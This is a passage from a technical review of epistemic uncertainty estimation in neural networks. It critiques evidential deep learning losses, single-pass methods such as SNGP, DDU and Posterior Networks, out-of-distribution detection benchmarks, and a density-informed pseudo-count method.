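The choice of $\lambda$ also affects the measured aleatoric uncertainty. The table applies the formula to an image that has ten possible classes but whose true label is certain, so its real aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

| $\lambda$ | Pseudo-count ($1/\lambda$) | Vacuity | Probability given to the true class | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
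|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.93 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the network estimates 1.49 nats of noise, out of a possible 2.30, for an image with no noise. It also assigns a probability of 0.55 to a class that is certain. More data would not correct either error. A very small $\lambda$ brings every column close to its correct limit, but the network's epistemic uncertainty is then the same tiny value for a training input with one label nearby as for one with a thousand.

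Many versions of EDL change the penalty. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) describes the usual recipe, which raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data and penalises only the evidence for wrong classes. This restriction avoids the result in the first row of the table, where a full penalty would hold the probability of the true class at 0.18, but it also removes any limit on the evidence for the true class. If the label is certain, the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows, so the optimum is zero uncertainty after a single example.

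### One prior for every label

A comparison with Bayes' rule shows where the sample size gets lost. For $N$ tosses of one coin, the Bayesian posterior is the distribution that minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[-\log\theta_{y_n}\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0)\big).$$

A Bayesian prior enters once, so its influence fades as labels accumulate. The evidential loss instead adds a penalty for every example, so the total penalty is $N\lambda$ times the divergence and grows as fast as the fit term. The optimum is therefore the same for a thousand independent coin tosses as for ten with the same proportion of heads, as with dropout at a fixed rate.

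The two expressions agree when $\lambda = 1/N$. A developer could therefore make the epistemic uncertainty vanish by lowering $\lambda$ as the training set grows. Bengs and colleagues considered this schedule and objected that someone outside the learner would still control its uncertainty. For a single coin, this objection seems too strong, since $1/N$ is the weight Bayes' rule gives.

With many different inputs, however, the schedule fails because it gives every training input the same pseudo-count. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, that count would be 1,000 for every training patient, including the only one aged 95. Uncertainty would go to zero with more data, but at any dataset size it would be the same for rare patients as for common ones. Distributional awareness requires a count of the labels near each input, which no single $\lambda$ can provide.

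### The theorems of 2022

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, had already found the main problem. They asked whether the losses used in evidential learning could meet conditions A1 (expected uncertainty falls with data) and A2 (the second-order distribution converges to the truth). Their three theorems cover repeated tosses of one coin and allow any second-order distribution, not only a Dirichlet.

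The first theorem covers losses without a penalty. It assumes a convex first-order loss, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. The log loss and the Brier score are convex. Suppose a learner's belief is split evenly between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads. The average log loss is 0.714, but it would be 0.693 if all the belief were on 50 per cent. The learner can therefore lower its loss by putting all its belief on the average prediction. The optimum is a point mass whatever the sample size, which violates A1.

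The second theorem adds the penalty, with a flat prior. It assumes that the first-order loss is strictly proper, so only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. It also assumes that, near the true probabilities $\theta^*$, the expected loss rises by less than a constant $\mathcal{L}$ times the distance $d$ from them. A2 then fails if some distribution $\tilde{Q}$ inside a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}$ of the truth satisfies

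$$\lambda \;>\; \frac{\mathcal{L}\;\tilde{Q}(\mathcal{N})\;\sup_{\theta\in\mathcal{N}} d(\theta,\theta^*)}{\mathrm{Ent}(\tilde{Q})}.$$

With a flat prior, the penalty amounts to a reward for entropy. When the condition holds, the reward for spreading out exceeds the extra loss from predictions slightly off the truth, so the optimal distribution stays spread out.

The third theorem covers small values of $\lambda$. For each distribution $Q$ that is not a point mass, let $\varepsilon_Q$ be a positive amount by which the loss falls, whatever the label, when the average prediction replaces $Q$. If $\lambda$ is no larger than the lowest value of $\varepsilon_Q/\mathrm{Ent}(Q)$ over all such $Q$, the optimum is again a point mass at every sample size.

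Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the second and third theorems, which take the entropy of a point mass to be 0. That is correct for a discrete outcome, but for a continuous quantity such as the probability of heads, the entropy goes to minus infinity as the distribution narrows to a point. A loss that rewards entropy is therefore infinite at a point mass, however small $\lambda$ is, so the third theorem fails. In the coin case, no positive $\lambda$ can meet its condition, because no distribution over the interval from 0 to 1 has an entropy above zero. The conclusion of the second theorem still holds in a stronger form, since the formula for the optimum violates A2 at every positive $\lambda$. The first theorem is unaffected because it has no penalty.

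A1 also fails at every positive $\lambda$, though not in the way the third theorem says. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.077 after one toss of a fair coin and approaches 0.139 as tosses accumulate. The pseudo-count stays at ten throughout, but the first toss always makes the coin look one-sided, and later tosses show that the outcome varies. The expected variance therefore rises with the sample size for any coin that can land both ways, which is the opposite of what A1 requires.

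### A simulation that disagrees with its conclusion

Bengs and colleagues also minimised the loss numerically for coin flips. They used squared error for the fit, searched over mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions and averaged ten runs. The table gives the resulting entropies for a fair coin, calculated by dividing the probability of heads into 1,000 bins. On this scale, a point mass has an entropy of zero and a uniform distribution has 9.97 bits.

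| $\lambda$ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 7.69 | 5.98 | 4.37 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

For every $\lambda$ of 0.1 or more, uncertainty decreases with each increase in sample size, although the paper concludes that it does not. The entropies depend almost entirely on $\lambda$ divided by the number of tosses. For example, $\lambda = 1$ with 100 tosses and $\lambda = 10$ with 1,000 tosses both give an entropy of 8.19.

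This pattern suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset rather than once per label, as in the paper's equations. With a single penalty, the optimum is close to a bell curve with variance $\lambda/2N$. That gives 8.19 bits for $\lambda = 1$ and 100 tosses, and 4.87 bits for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 tosses, as in the table. A penalty on every label would give about 9.7 bits at $\lambda = 0.1$ for any number of tosses. The row for $\lambda = 0.00001$ is a partial exception, because a single penalty would give about 1.5 bits after ten tosses, while the table shows zero.

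If this explanation is right, the simulation tested a loss much closer to Bayes' rule than the one in the theorems. In the most extreme case, $\lambda = 10$ with 100,000 tosses, 4.87 bits corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.007, compared with 0.0016 for a Bayesian posterior. The reported uncertainty is thus several times too large but still small, although Bengs and colleagues describe the optimum for large $\lambda$ as still far from a point mass after a huge number of tosses. The case against evidential losses therefore has to rely on the optimum and on experiments with real networks.

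### What trained networks report

Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of data, using both real images and points from three clusters in a plane. Accuracy on real test images rose with more training data, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. Across separate runs, the measured aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, as the formula predicts.

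They then tested how well the networks could detect OOD inputs. The training images came from CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were house numbers, clothing, small photographs from another collection and distorted versions of CIFAR-10 images. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and smaller values gave better detection. At 0.0001, which worked best, the target gives every training image a pseudo-count of 10,000. That is an implausible amount of evidence for a single image, since the whole training set had only 40,000 images.

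A small $\lambda$ probably helps because it sets a higher target for the outputs on familiar images, so the outputs on unfamiliar ones can fall further below it. Shen and colleagues compare this with a 2020 OOD detector based on free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of a classifier's exponentiated outputs. That method trains the classifier to give low energy to familiar inputs and high energy to examples of unfamiliar ones. In an evidential network whose Dirichlet parameters are exponentials of its outputs, the energy is $-\log\beta_0$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the target energy is about −9.2 for familiar inputs and −2.3 for OOD examples, if training includes them. On this reading, the network's score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones but does not measure how much the network has learned about either.

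An experiment with a simpler loss supports this reading. Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of a chosen target. The new loss involves no second-order distribution, yet OOD detection was about as good as before.

The comparison with the energy detector is closest for methods that train on OOD examples. Without them, the loss doesn't constrain the outputs away from the training data. Belief matching could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them in the test with three clusters. It did very well on images, with an AUROC of 0.975 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. That success must come from how the network's features respond to unfamiliar images, which the loss doesn't control. Training on OOD examples isn't reliable either. A Prior Network that used CIFAR-100 images as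 its OOD examples had an AUROC of only 0.726 on house numbers, and Prior Network results improved when Shen and colleagues removed the network's batch-normalisation layers.

### Bootstrap distillation

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single trained network. Uncertainty about the class probabilities should reflect how much they would change if training had gone differently, and one network has nothing to compare itself with. They therefore create the variation first and train an evidential network to reproduce it:

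1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing 80 per cent of the examples.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Collect the 100 probability vectors that the classifiers predict for each training input.
4. Train one evidential network to output the Dirichlet distribution that best fits those 100 vectors.

The last step gives the network examples of class-probability vectors, which ordinary labels don't provide. When the classifiers agree, the vectors are close together and the best-fitting Dirichlet distribution is narrow. In the experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. Shen and colleagues have not proved that this uncertainty goes to zero for deep networks, but they expect that a proof is possible if the classifiers' predictions become normally distributed with a shrinking variance.

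The method still runs one network at prediction time, but it needs 100 others during training. Performance improved as the number of classifiers rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100, so using fewer to save compute worsens the results. The gain over methods that need less compute depends on the task. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, bootstrap distillation had an average AUROC of 0.949 over the four kinds of unfamiliar image, against 0.943 for belief matching. On CIFAR-100, an older method that distils 100 networks trained from different random starts averaged 0.757, against 0.706 for belief matching. Shen and colleagues report that bootstrap distillation was also among the best there.

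Uncertainty can fall with more data and still be the wrong size. The subsets overlap heavily, which makes the classifiers too similar. For a coin, the variance of the proportion of heads across 80 per cent subsets is only about a quarter of the Bayesian posterior variance, whereas the random reweighting of Jain and Bates gives nearly all of it. In deep networks, random starts add some variation, but nothing ensures that the total is correct. The evidential network also learns the classifiers' disagreement only at training inputs, so its output for an unfamiliar image is still an extrapolation.

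### A Bayesian reinterpretation

Liu, Gao and colleagues defend EDL as a generalised form of Bayesian inference. In their version of the update, a label adds an evidence strength $\tau = 1/\lambda$, instead of 1, to the Dirichlet parameter of its class. The network learns to output the result of this update for each input. This gives the loss a coherent derivation, but the update uses only a single label, so the resulting uncertainty still does not depend on the sample size.

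They accept that the uncertainty does not reach zero even with infinite data, but answer that it was never epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense. A full Bayesian treatment has one distribution over the network's weights and another over the class probabilities given those weights. EDL keeps only the second, and they call its spread "distributional uncertainty". In their tests on distorted CIFAR-10 images, vacuity followed the mutual information of the Dirichlet distribution as the distortion grew, while an ensemble's disagreement followed a different curve.

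The first of these results is almost a mathematical necessity, because when the sum of the parameters $\beta_0$ is large, mutual information is about $(K-1)/(2\beta_0)$ and vacuity is proportional to $1/\beta_0$. The two therefore rise and fall together whether or not $\beta_0$ reflects real evidence. Renaming the quantity "distributional uncertainty" does not remove the difficulty either. Shen and colleagues define distributional uncertainty as a lack of knowledge due to a mismatch between training and test data, and say that it too should vanish within the support as data accumulate. If an input lies in the middle of the training data and its class probabilities are known exactly, there is no mismatch or lack of knowledge for the remaining spread to represent.

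Liu, Gao and colleagues propose GEDL, which no longer fixes the evidence strength but calculates it by dividing a constant by a running total of the network's Dirichlet parameters over training. They describe this as controlling the effective sample size, but the formula has no term for the number of examples. Longer training lowers $\tau$ and so strengthens the pull towards the prior, whereas Bayes' rule would weaken it as examples accumulate. GEDL improved detection of house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking score where 1 is perfect, was 0.926, against 0.850 for the best earlier variant. But on CIFAR-100 images it scored lower, at 0.854 against 0.877.

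### A mixture of experts

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, replace the single Dirichlet distribution with a mixture. Their model, MoDEX, has one "advocate" for each class. All the advocates share the same evidence $\alpha(x)$, and advocate $k$ adds an amount $\tau_k(x)$ in favour of its own class. The second-order distribution is

$$Q(x) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k(x)\,\mathrm{Dir}\big(\alpha(x)+\tau_k(x)\,e_k\big),$$

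where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and the weights $\omega_k(x)$ express how plausible each advocate is. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by total variance, which splits exactly into disagreement between advocates and uncertainty within each one. A single Dirichlet distribution can't represent two confident but conflicting opinions, and this mixture can.

On CIFAR-10, MoDEX classified 92.5 per cent of test images correctly, against 88.5 per cent for standard EDL. Its area under the precision-recall curve for house numbers was 0.916, against 0.823 for EDL. That gap widened to 0.721 against 0.520 when training examples were very unevenly divided among the classes. These tests measure accuracy and ranking, so they don't show whether uncertainty falls as the training set grows.

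The loss gives no reason to expect uncertainty to shrink with data, because none of its terms measures the width of the predicted distribution. One term compares the label with the average prediction, another compares it with the weights, and the last compares a smoothed version of it with the relative sizes of the $\tau_k$. For a fair coin, suppose both weights are one half and both $\tau_k$ equal 1. If the shared evidence is $(1, 1)$, the mixture of Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) is exactly uniform, which represents complete ignorance. If the shared evidence is $(1000, 1000)$, the mixture has a standard deviation of only 0.011. The loss is the same in both cases because the average prediction is still one half and the weights and $\tau_k$ have not changed.

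Standard EDL has a unique optimum, though it is the wrong one. Jürgens and colleagues proved in 2024 that the optimum is not unique for a family of losses common in evidential regression, and MoDEX has the same ambiguity. Its reported uncertainty therefore depends on the network's design and the path training takes. Yoon and Kim limit how sharply the shared evidence can change between similar inputs, which may help with unfamiliar images but doesn't tie the amount of evidence to the number of labels.

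## Can a network measure how far an input lies from its training data?

Evidential losses put little constraint on a network's output away from the training data. Several other methods try to measure unfamiliarity directly, by comparing the learned features of a new input with those of the training inputs. They need only one network, run once per input. But they work only if unfamiliar inputs have features that differ from those of the training inputs, and ordinary classifier training does not ensure this.

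Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three classes of CIFAR-10 images: airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95 per cent accurate on those classes. When they showed it dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A classifier that only has to tell cats from vehicles can rely on fur or legs, and dogs have both. Li and colleagues scored unfamiliarity by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much features normally vary in each direction. Its AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance.

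As an example of feature collapse, suppose an input has two coordinates and only the first distinguishes the classes. A network that keeps only the first gives the points (1, 0) and (1, 1000) identical features, and no later layer can recover the distance between them. More examples of the same classes wouldn't help, because the second coordinate still wouldn't distinguish them.

### SNGP

SNGP, the network that Liu and colleagues designed from their minimax argument, tries to prevent collapse by limiting how far each layer can distort distances. Many modern networks consist mostly of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input: $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than $\alpha$ times the distance between the inputs, then

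$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, a block can't map two different inputs to the same point. SNGP controls $\alpha$ by spectral normalization. At each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen bound.

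The guarantee is weak in a deep network because the limits for each block multiply. With twelve blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, a distance can shrink to 0.02 per cent of its original size or grow 130-fold. The proof also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, which is rarely true of image classifiers. Liu and colleagues accept that exact preservation is impossible in practice. They also consider it undesirable, because a very tight bound forces each block to leave its input almost unchanged. They therefore tune the bound.

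In practice the bound is often too loose for the proof to apply. Any bound of 1 or more permits the correction $g(x) = -x$, which maps every input to zero. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package with a large benchmark of uncertainty methods, sets the bound to 6. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) also objects that methods of this kind usually preserve the Euclidean distance between inputs. If that distance means little, as with the pixels of two photographs, preserving it can make a network sensitive to differences that don't matter.

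SNGP's second component is an approximate Gaussian process in place of the usual output layer. An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with one row for every training example. SNGP instead passes the features $h(x)$ through $D$ random waves, 1,024 of them in the main experiments:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\;\cos\big(W h(x) + b\big).$$

The random numbers in $W$ and $b$ stay fixed. The product $\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$ is then close to $\exp(-\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2/2)$, the RBF kernel, so a linear layer on top of $\phi$ behaves much like a Gaussian process. A Laplace approximation supplies the uncertainty of that layer's weights. With two classes and a prior variance of 1, the inverse of their covariance matrix is

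$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. The variance of the logit at a new input is $\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)$.

Every training example adds a term to the sum, so the variance falls as data accumulate. If $n$ examples share the same features and each has a predicted probability of one half, their variance is $1/(1+n/4)$, which is 0.29 after ten examples and 0.004 after a thousand. An input whose features have almost no overlap with theirs keeps a variance near 1. With good features, SNGP therefore meets both requirements over ordinary sample sizes. With unlimited data, it would lose distributional awareness, because sufficiently varied examples would determine all 1,024 weights and remove the variance everywhere.

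Liu and colleagues also suggest a version for endless streams of data, but it isn't asymptotically consistent. It replaces the running sum with a moving average over batches, which levels off at the contribution of one average batch. With 128 examples per batch, the layer's uncertainty would settle at the level appropriate to 128 examples, however long the stream ran.

The original results were good for their time, but they don't show that preserving distances was the reason. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 an AUROC of 0.946 for an ordinary network, 0.960 for SNGP, and 0.964 for the Gaussian process layer without spectral normalization. Spectral normalization helped in a language task, where a network had to sort requests to a digital assistant among 150 services and detect requests that fitted none of them. The ordinary network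 scored 0.897, the Gaussian process layer alone 0.941, and the full method 0.969.

### Densities of learned features

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) also uses residual blocks and spectral normalization, but keeps the ordinary output layer. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the negative log density of a new input's features under the mixture of these distributions. For aleatoric uncertainty, it uses the entropy of the output layer's prediction.

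Far from the data, this score rises with the square of the distance. For a single class with one feature that follows a standard normal distribution, the score is 0.9 at the centre, 5.4 at three standard deviations and 50.9 at ten. More data make the estimated mean and variance more accurate, but the score at the centre stays at about 0.9 whether there are a hundred examples or a million. DDU lacks asymptotic consistency because its score contains the density but not the sample size.

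A Posterior Network includes the sample size. An encoder compresses each input into a short vector $z$, called its latent representation, and a separate normalizing flow for each class estimates the density of $z$ in that class. The Dirichlet parameter for class $k$ is

$$\beta_k = 1 + N_k\,p(z \mid k),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples of the class. With 5,000 examples and a density of 0.02, the pseudo-count is 100. Far from every class, the densities are close to zero, so all the parameters are close to 1 and vacuity is close to its maximum of 1. If the training set becomes ten times larger and the densities stay the same, so do all the proportions among the pseudo-counts, but each one is ten times as large and vacuity falls towards zero. On paper, the formula satisfies both requirements.

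Training can undo this, because Posterior Networks use the same evidential loss, whose optimum is a total pseudo-count of $1/\lambda$ at any sample size. Hofman and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00001, so the target is 100,000. For an image whose label is certain, a class with 5,000 examples reaches that target at a density of 20, and a class with 50,000 examples reaches it at a density of 2. The encoder and the flows train together and can produce either density by squeezing or stretching the latent space. At the optimum, the density cancels the factor $N_k$, so the reported uncertainty doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

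Estimating the density is also hard. Shen and colleagues found that density models work poorly even in latent spaces with a moderate number of dimensions. Halving the radius of a neighbourhood divides its volume by 64 in six dimensions and by 65,536 in sixteen. Hofman and colleagues used six dimensions for CIFAR-10 and sixteen for ImageNet, which has about 1,280 training images per class. An accurate local estimate in sixteen dimensions would need far more images per class, unless the flow's built-in assumptions suited the data.

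Besides preserving distances, another remedy for feature collapse is to make the network keep more information about its input. Postels and colleagues describe methods that do this, for example by adding a second task in which the network has to reconstruct the input from its features. Invertible networks can't lose any information until the final classification step. However, keeping the information doesn't ensure that a density model will use it to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Invertible networks also restrict the architecture and can be unstable to train.

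### Tests under gradual shift

A detector can separate two very different datasets and still be of little use when inputs change gradually, such as when a camera lens gets dirty. Postels and colleagues tested this by rotating images of digits and clothing in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180, and by adding increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. They measured whether predictions with higher uncertainty were more often wrong. A score of 0 means a random ordering and 100 means a perfect one, and each score is an average over five training runs.

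On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout scored 65.5, a deep ensemble 60.6 and an ordinary network 43.4. DUE, which resembles SNGP but approximates the Gaussian process differently, scored 59.6. SNGP also performed about as well as dropout and ensembles on most of the datasets. DDU did not, scoring 38.3 on handwritten digits against 54.1 for an ordinary network. Its density score measures how unusual the features are, not how likely the classifier is to be wrong. For example, a 6 rotated upside down looks like a normal 9, so a good measure of unfamiliarity would rate it as familiar even though the classifier got it wrong.

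The most promising methods did worse when Postels and colleagues extended them to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. Under realistic shifts, the single-run methods' uncertainty tracked errors considerably less well than Monte Carlo dropout's.

### Newer comparisons

Hofman and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark tests all three designs on the same networks and data, with three training runs each. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and the far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images show objects outside its 1,000 classes, many of them easy to confuse with those classes, and the far-OOD images are textures and wildlife photographs. The table shows the AUROC of each method's epistemic score.

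| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Posterior Network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP and the Posterior Network did worse than the plain network in every column, and on ImageNet the Posterior Network was close to chance. DDU did well on CIFAR-10 and on the far ImageNet images, but badly on the near ones, where the differences are smallest. The ensemble beat the plain network throughout. The best results on near ImageNet images, up to 0.806, came from methods that turn the predictions of several networks into a range of possible probabilities for each class.

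The comparison may be unfair to SNGP and DDU on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned a network with ordinary pre-trained weights for 20 epochs, so they applied spectral normalization only after the features had formed. They also scored SNGP by mutual information, whereas Liu and colleagues used the highest class probability, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Neither point explains the CIFAR-10 results for the Posterior Network, which was trained from scratch and evaluated with its own standard score.

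The benchmark also tested whether the scores help to choose which examples to label next. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, DDU networks averaged 69.3 per cent accuracy over the rounds of labelling when examples were chosen by feature density, and 83.9 per cent when they were chosen by predictive entropy. A plain network with randomly chosen examples reached 87.5 per cent. One likely reason is that points at the edges of a normal distribution have low density however many of them are labelled, so choosing by density keeps selecting outliers.

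*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026) examined how the shape of the feature space affects the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Ray trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls the features of each class towards their average. The detector combined Mahalanobis distance with two other scores, using features from an early and a late layer. Its average AUROC over house numbers, part of CIFAR-100 and random noise was 0.9366 with CenterLoss and 0.9483 without it. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters leave less room between classes and distort the covariance that Mahalanobis distance depends on.

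The result fits the feature collapse explanation, since penalizing variation within a class rewards a network for discarding that variation. But the difference of 0.012 is small, and Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Ray's comparison with other methods is even weaker. The small network that combined the three scores had trained on house numbers and noise, two of the three kinds of image in the test. On the CIFAR-100 images, which were not in its training data, the AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.878 for a deep ensemble. Ray also reports that leaving house numbers out of this training lowered the AUROC on them to 0.891. But the paper's table lists 0.891 as the AUROC on CIFAR-100, and the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.916 to 0.922.

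### Why generative models can prefer unfamiliar images

Researchers have repeatedly found that generative models of raw images give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they trained on. This happens even though the models assign a probability to every pixel, and so account for details that a classifier discards. Part of the explanation is that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, as Le Lan and Dinh showed. Another part is that, in many dimensions, samples from a distribution usually don't fall where its density is highest.

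A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose the training distribution instead produced 3,072 independent standard normal values. The most probable point would have every value at zero, like a plain grey image, but samples would almost never fall near it, because their squared distance from zero is close to 3,072. If the unfamiliar images had half the standard deviation, and so less contrast, a perfect model of the training distribution would give them log-likelihoods about 1,150 nats higher, on average, than its own samples. House numbers tend to be smoother and lower in contrast than CIFAR-10 photographs, which probably helps explain why they can receive such high likelihoods.

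One fix is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. This would catch the low-contrast images in the example, but in general it requires a definition of what counts as typical. Li and colleagues point out that different definitions lead to very different detectors, with no clear reason to prefer one.

Their deeper objection is that the likelihood answers a different question from the one a detector asks. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

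$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{in-distribution})},$$

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their illustration, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have a variance of 1. A correct model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean further and further to the left makes it fit the data worse and worse, but raises the AUROC to 0.921. The wrong model is better here only because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right. If their mean were −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079. Nothing in the training data indicates which way to move the mean.

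Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real networks. They fitted a normal distribution to each class of ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, much as DDU does, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a generic one that treats all directions alike. The fit became worse, but detection improved at every step. In normalizing flows trained on photographs of celebrities, higher likelihood for such photographs didn't reliably improve detection of CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, also failed badly.

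### An oracle with access to both sides

Poor results from one score might mean only that a better score is needed. To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has this advantage. They used features from four networks trained on ImageNet and tested the oracle on new images from the same two sources. On the harder datasets, it still couldn't completely separate the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones.

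They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on features, which is too strong. Their oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If unfamiliar inputs lay on both sides of a familiar cluster, a distance score would separate the two groups perfectly while the oracle did no better than chance. The experiment still shows that much of the relevant information is missing or hard to extract, even with the answers available. The overlap between dogs and cats is a simpler example of the same problem.

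Even information that the features contain can be hard to use without knowing what to look for. Mahalanobis distance counts every direction of the feature space, including many that don't help detect a given kind of unfamiliar input. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, chosen with access to the unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one kind of image were poor for others. With features from a small vision transformer, the directions that best identified unfamiliar objects made it harder to detect textures and wildlife. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs the network will receive can't choose the directions in advance.

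Larger models and more varied training data help, because a network that has to distinguish more things keeps more information. This is why Li and colleagues recommend pre-training on many classes. But progress on the hardest images is slow. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC for objects outside ImageNet's classes stayed below 0.95, and the best practical detector scored lower.

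## Can one method meet both requirements?

Carlotti and colleagues designed Density-Informed Pseudo-count EDL (DIP-EDL) to meet both requirements. An ordinary evidential network is trained toward the same pseudo-count at every training input, a constant the developer sets in advance. In a test with 100,000 points from two well-separated clusters, a trained network's average vacuity stayed within 0.001 of the value implied by that constant, for all six constants tested. DIP-EDL instead estimates how many training examples lie near the input and uses that estimate as the pseudo-count.

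If $n$ training inputs come from a distribution with density $p(x)$, a small region around $x$ contains about $n\,p(x)$ of them times the region's volume. The method leaves out the volume, which amounts to setting it to 1. A share $p(k \mid x)$ of the nearby examples should have label $k$, so adding the expected label counts to the prior gives the Dirichlet parameters

$$\beta_k(x) \;=\; \alpha_k + n\,p(x)\,p(k \mid x).$$

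The true $p(x)$ and $p(k \mid x)$ are unknown, so the developer separately trains a density estimator to approximate the first and a classifier to approximate the second. Neither model needs an evidential loss. The classifier can be a neural network or another model, such as a random forest. Each prediction requires only one run of each model.

Suppose there are two classes with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the prior is flat, and both estimates are exact.

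| Density at the input | Sample size | Pseudo-count | Dirichlet parameters | Predicted probability of first class | Standard deviation | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | (36, 16) | 0.692 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | (35,001, 15,001) | 0.700 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | (1.0007, 1.0003) | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.9995 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.567 | 0.248 | 0.67 |
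| 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | (701, 301) | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 examples, the method's uncertainty is fairly low at the common input and almost maximal at the rare one, as distributional awareness requires. With more examples, its uncertainty shrinks at both inputs and its predictions approach 0.7, as asymptotic consistency requires. The two requirements don't conflict because distributional awareness compares inputs at a fixed sample size, while asymptotic consistency concerns what happens at each input as the sample grows. Uncertainty shrinks more slowly at the rare input, where vacuity takes 18 million examples to fall to 0.1 (a pseudo-count of 18), compared with 360 at the common one.

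### The concentration theorem

Carlotti and colleagues prove that the second-order distribution converges to a point mass on the true class probabilities. The theorem assumes that the density estimate and the classifier's probabilities both converge to the true values at the input. The proof also requires the true density there to be positive, because otherwise the pseudo-count may not grow.

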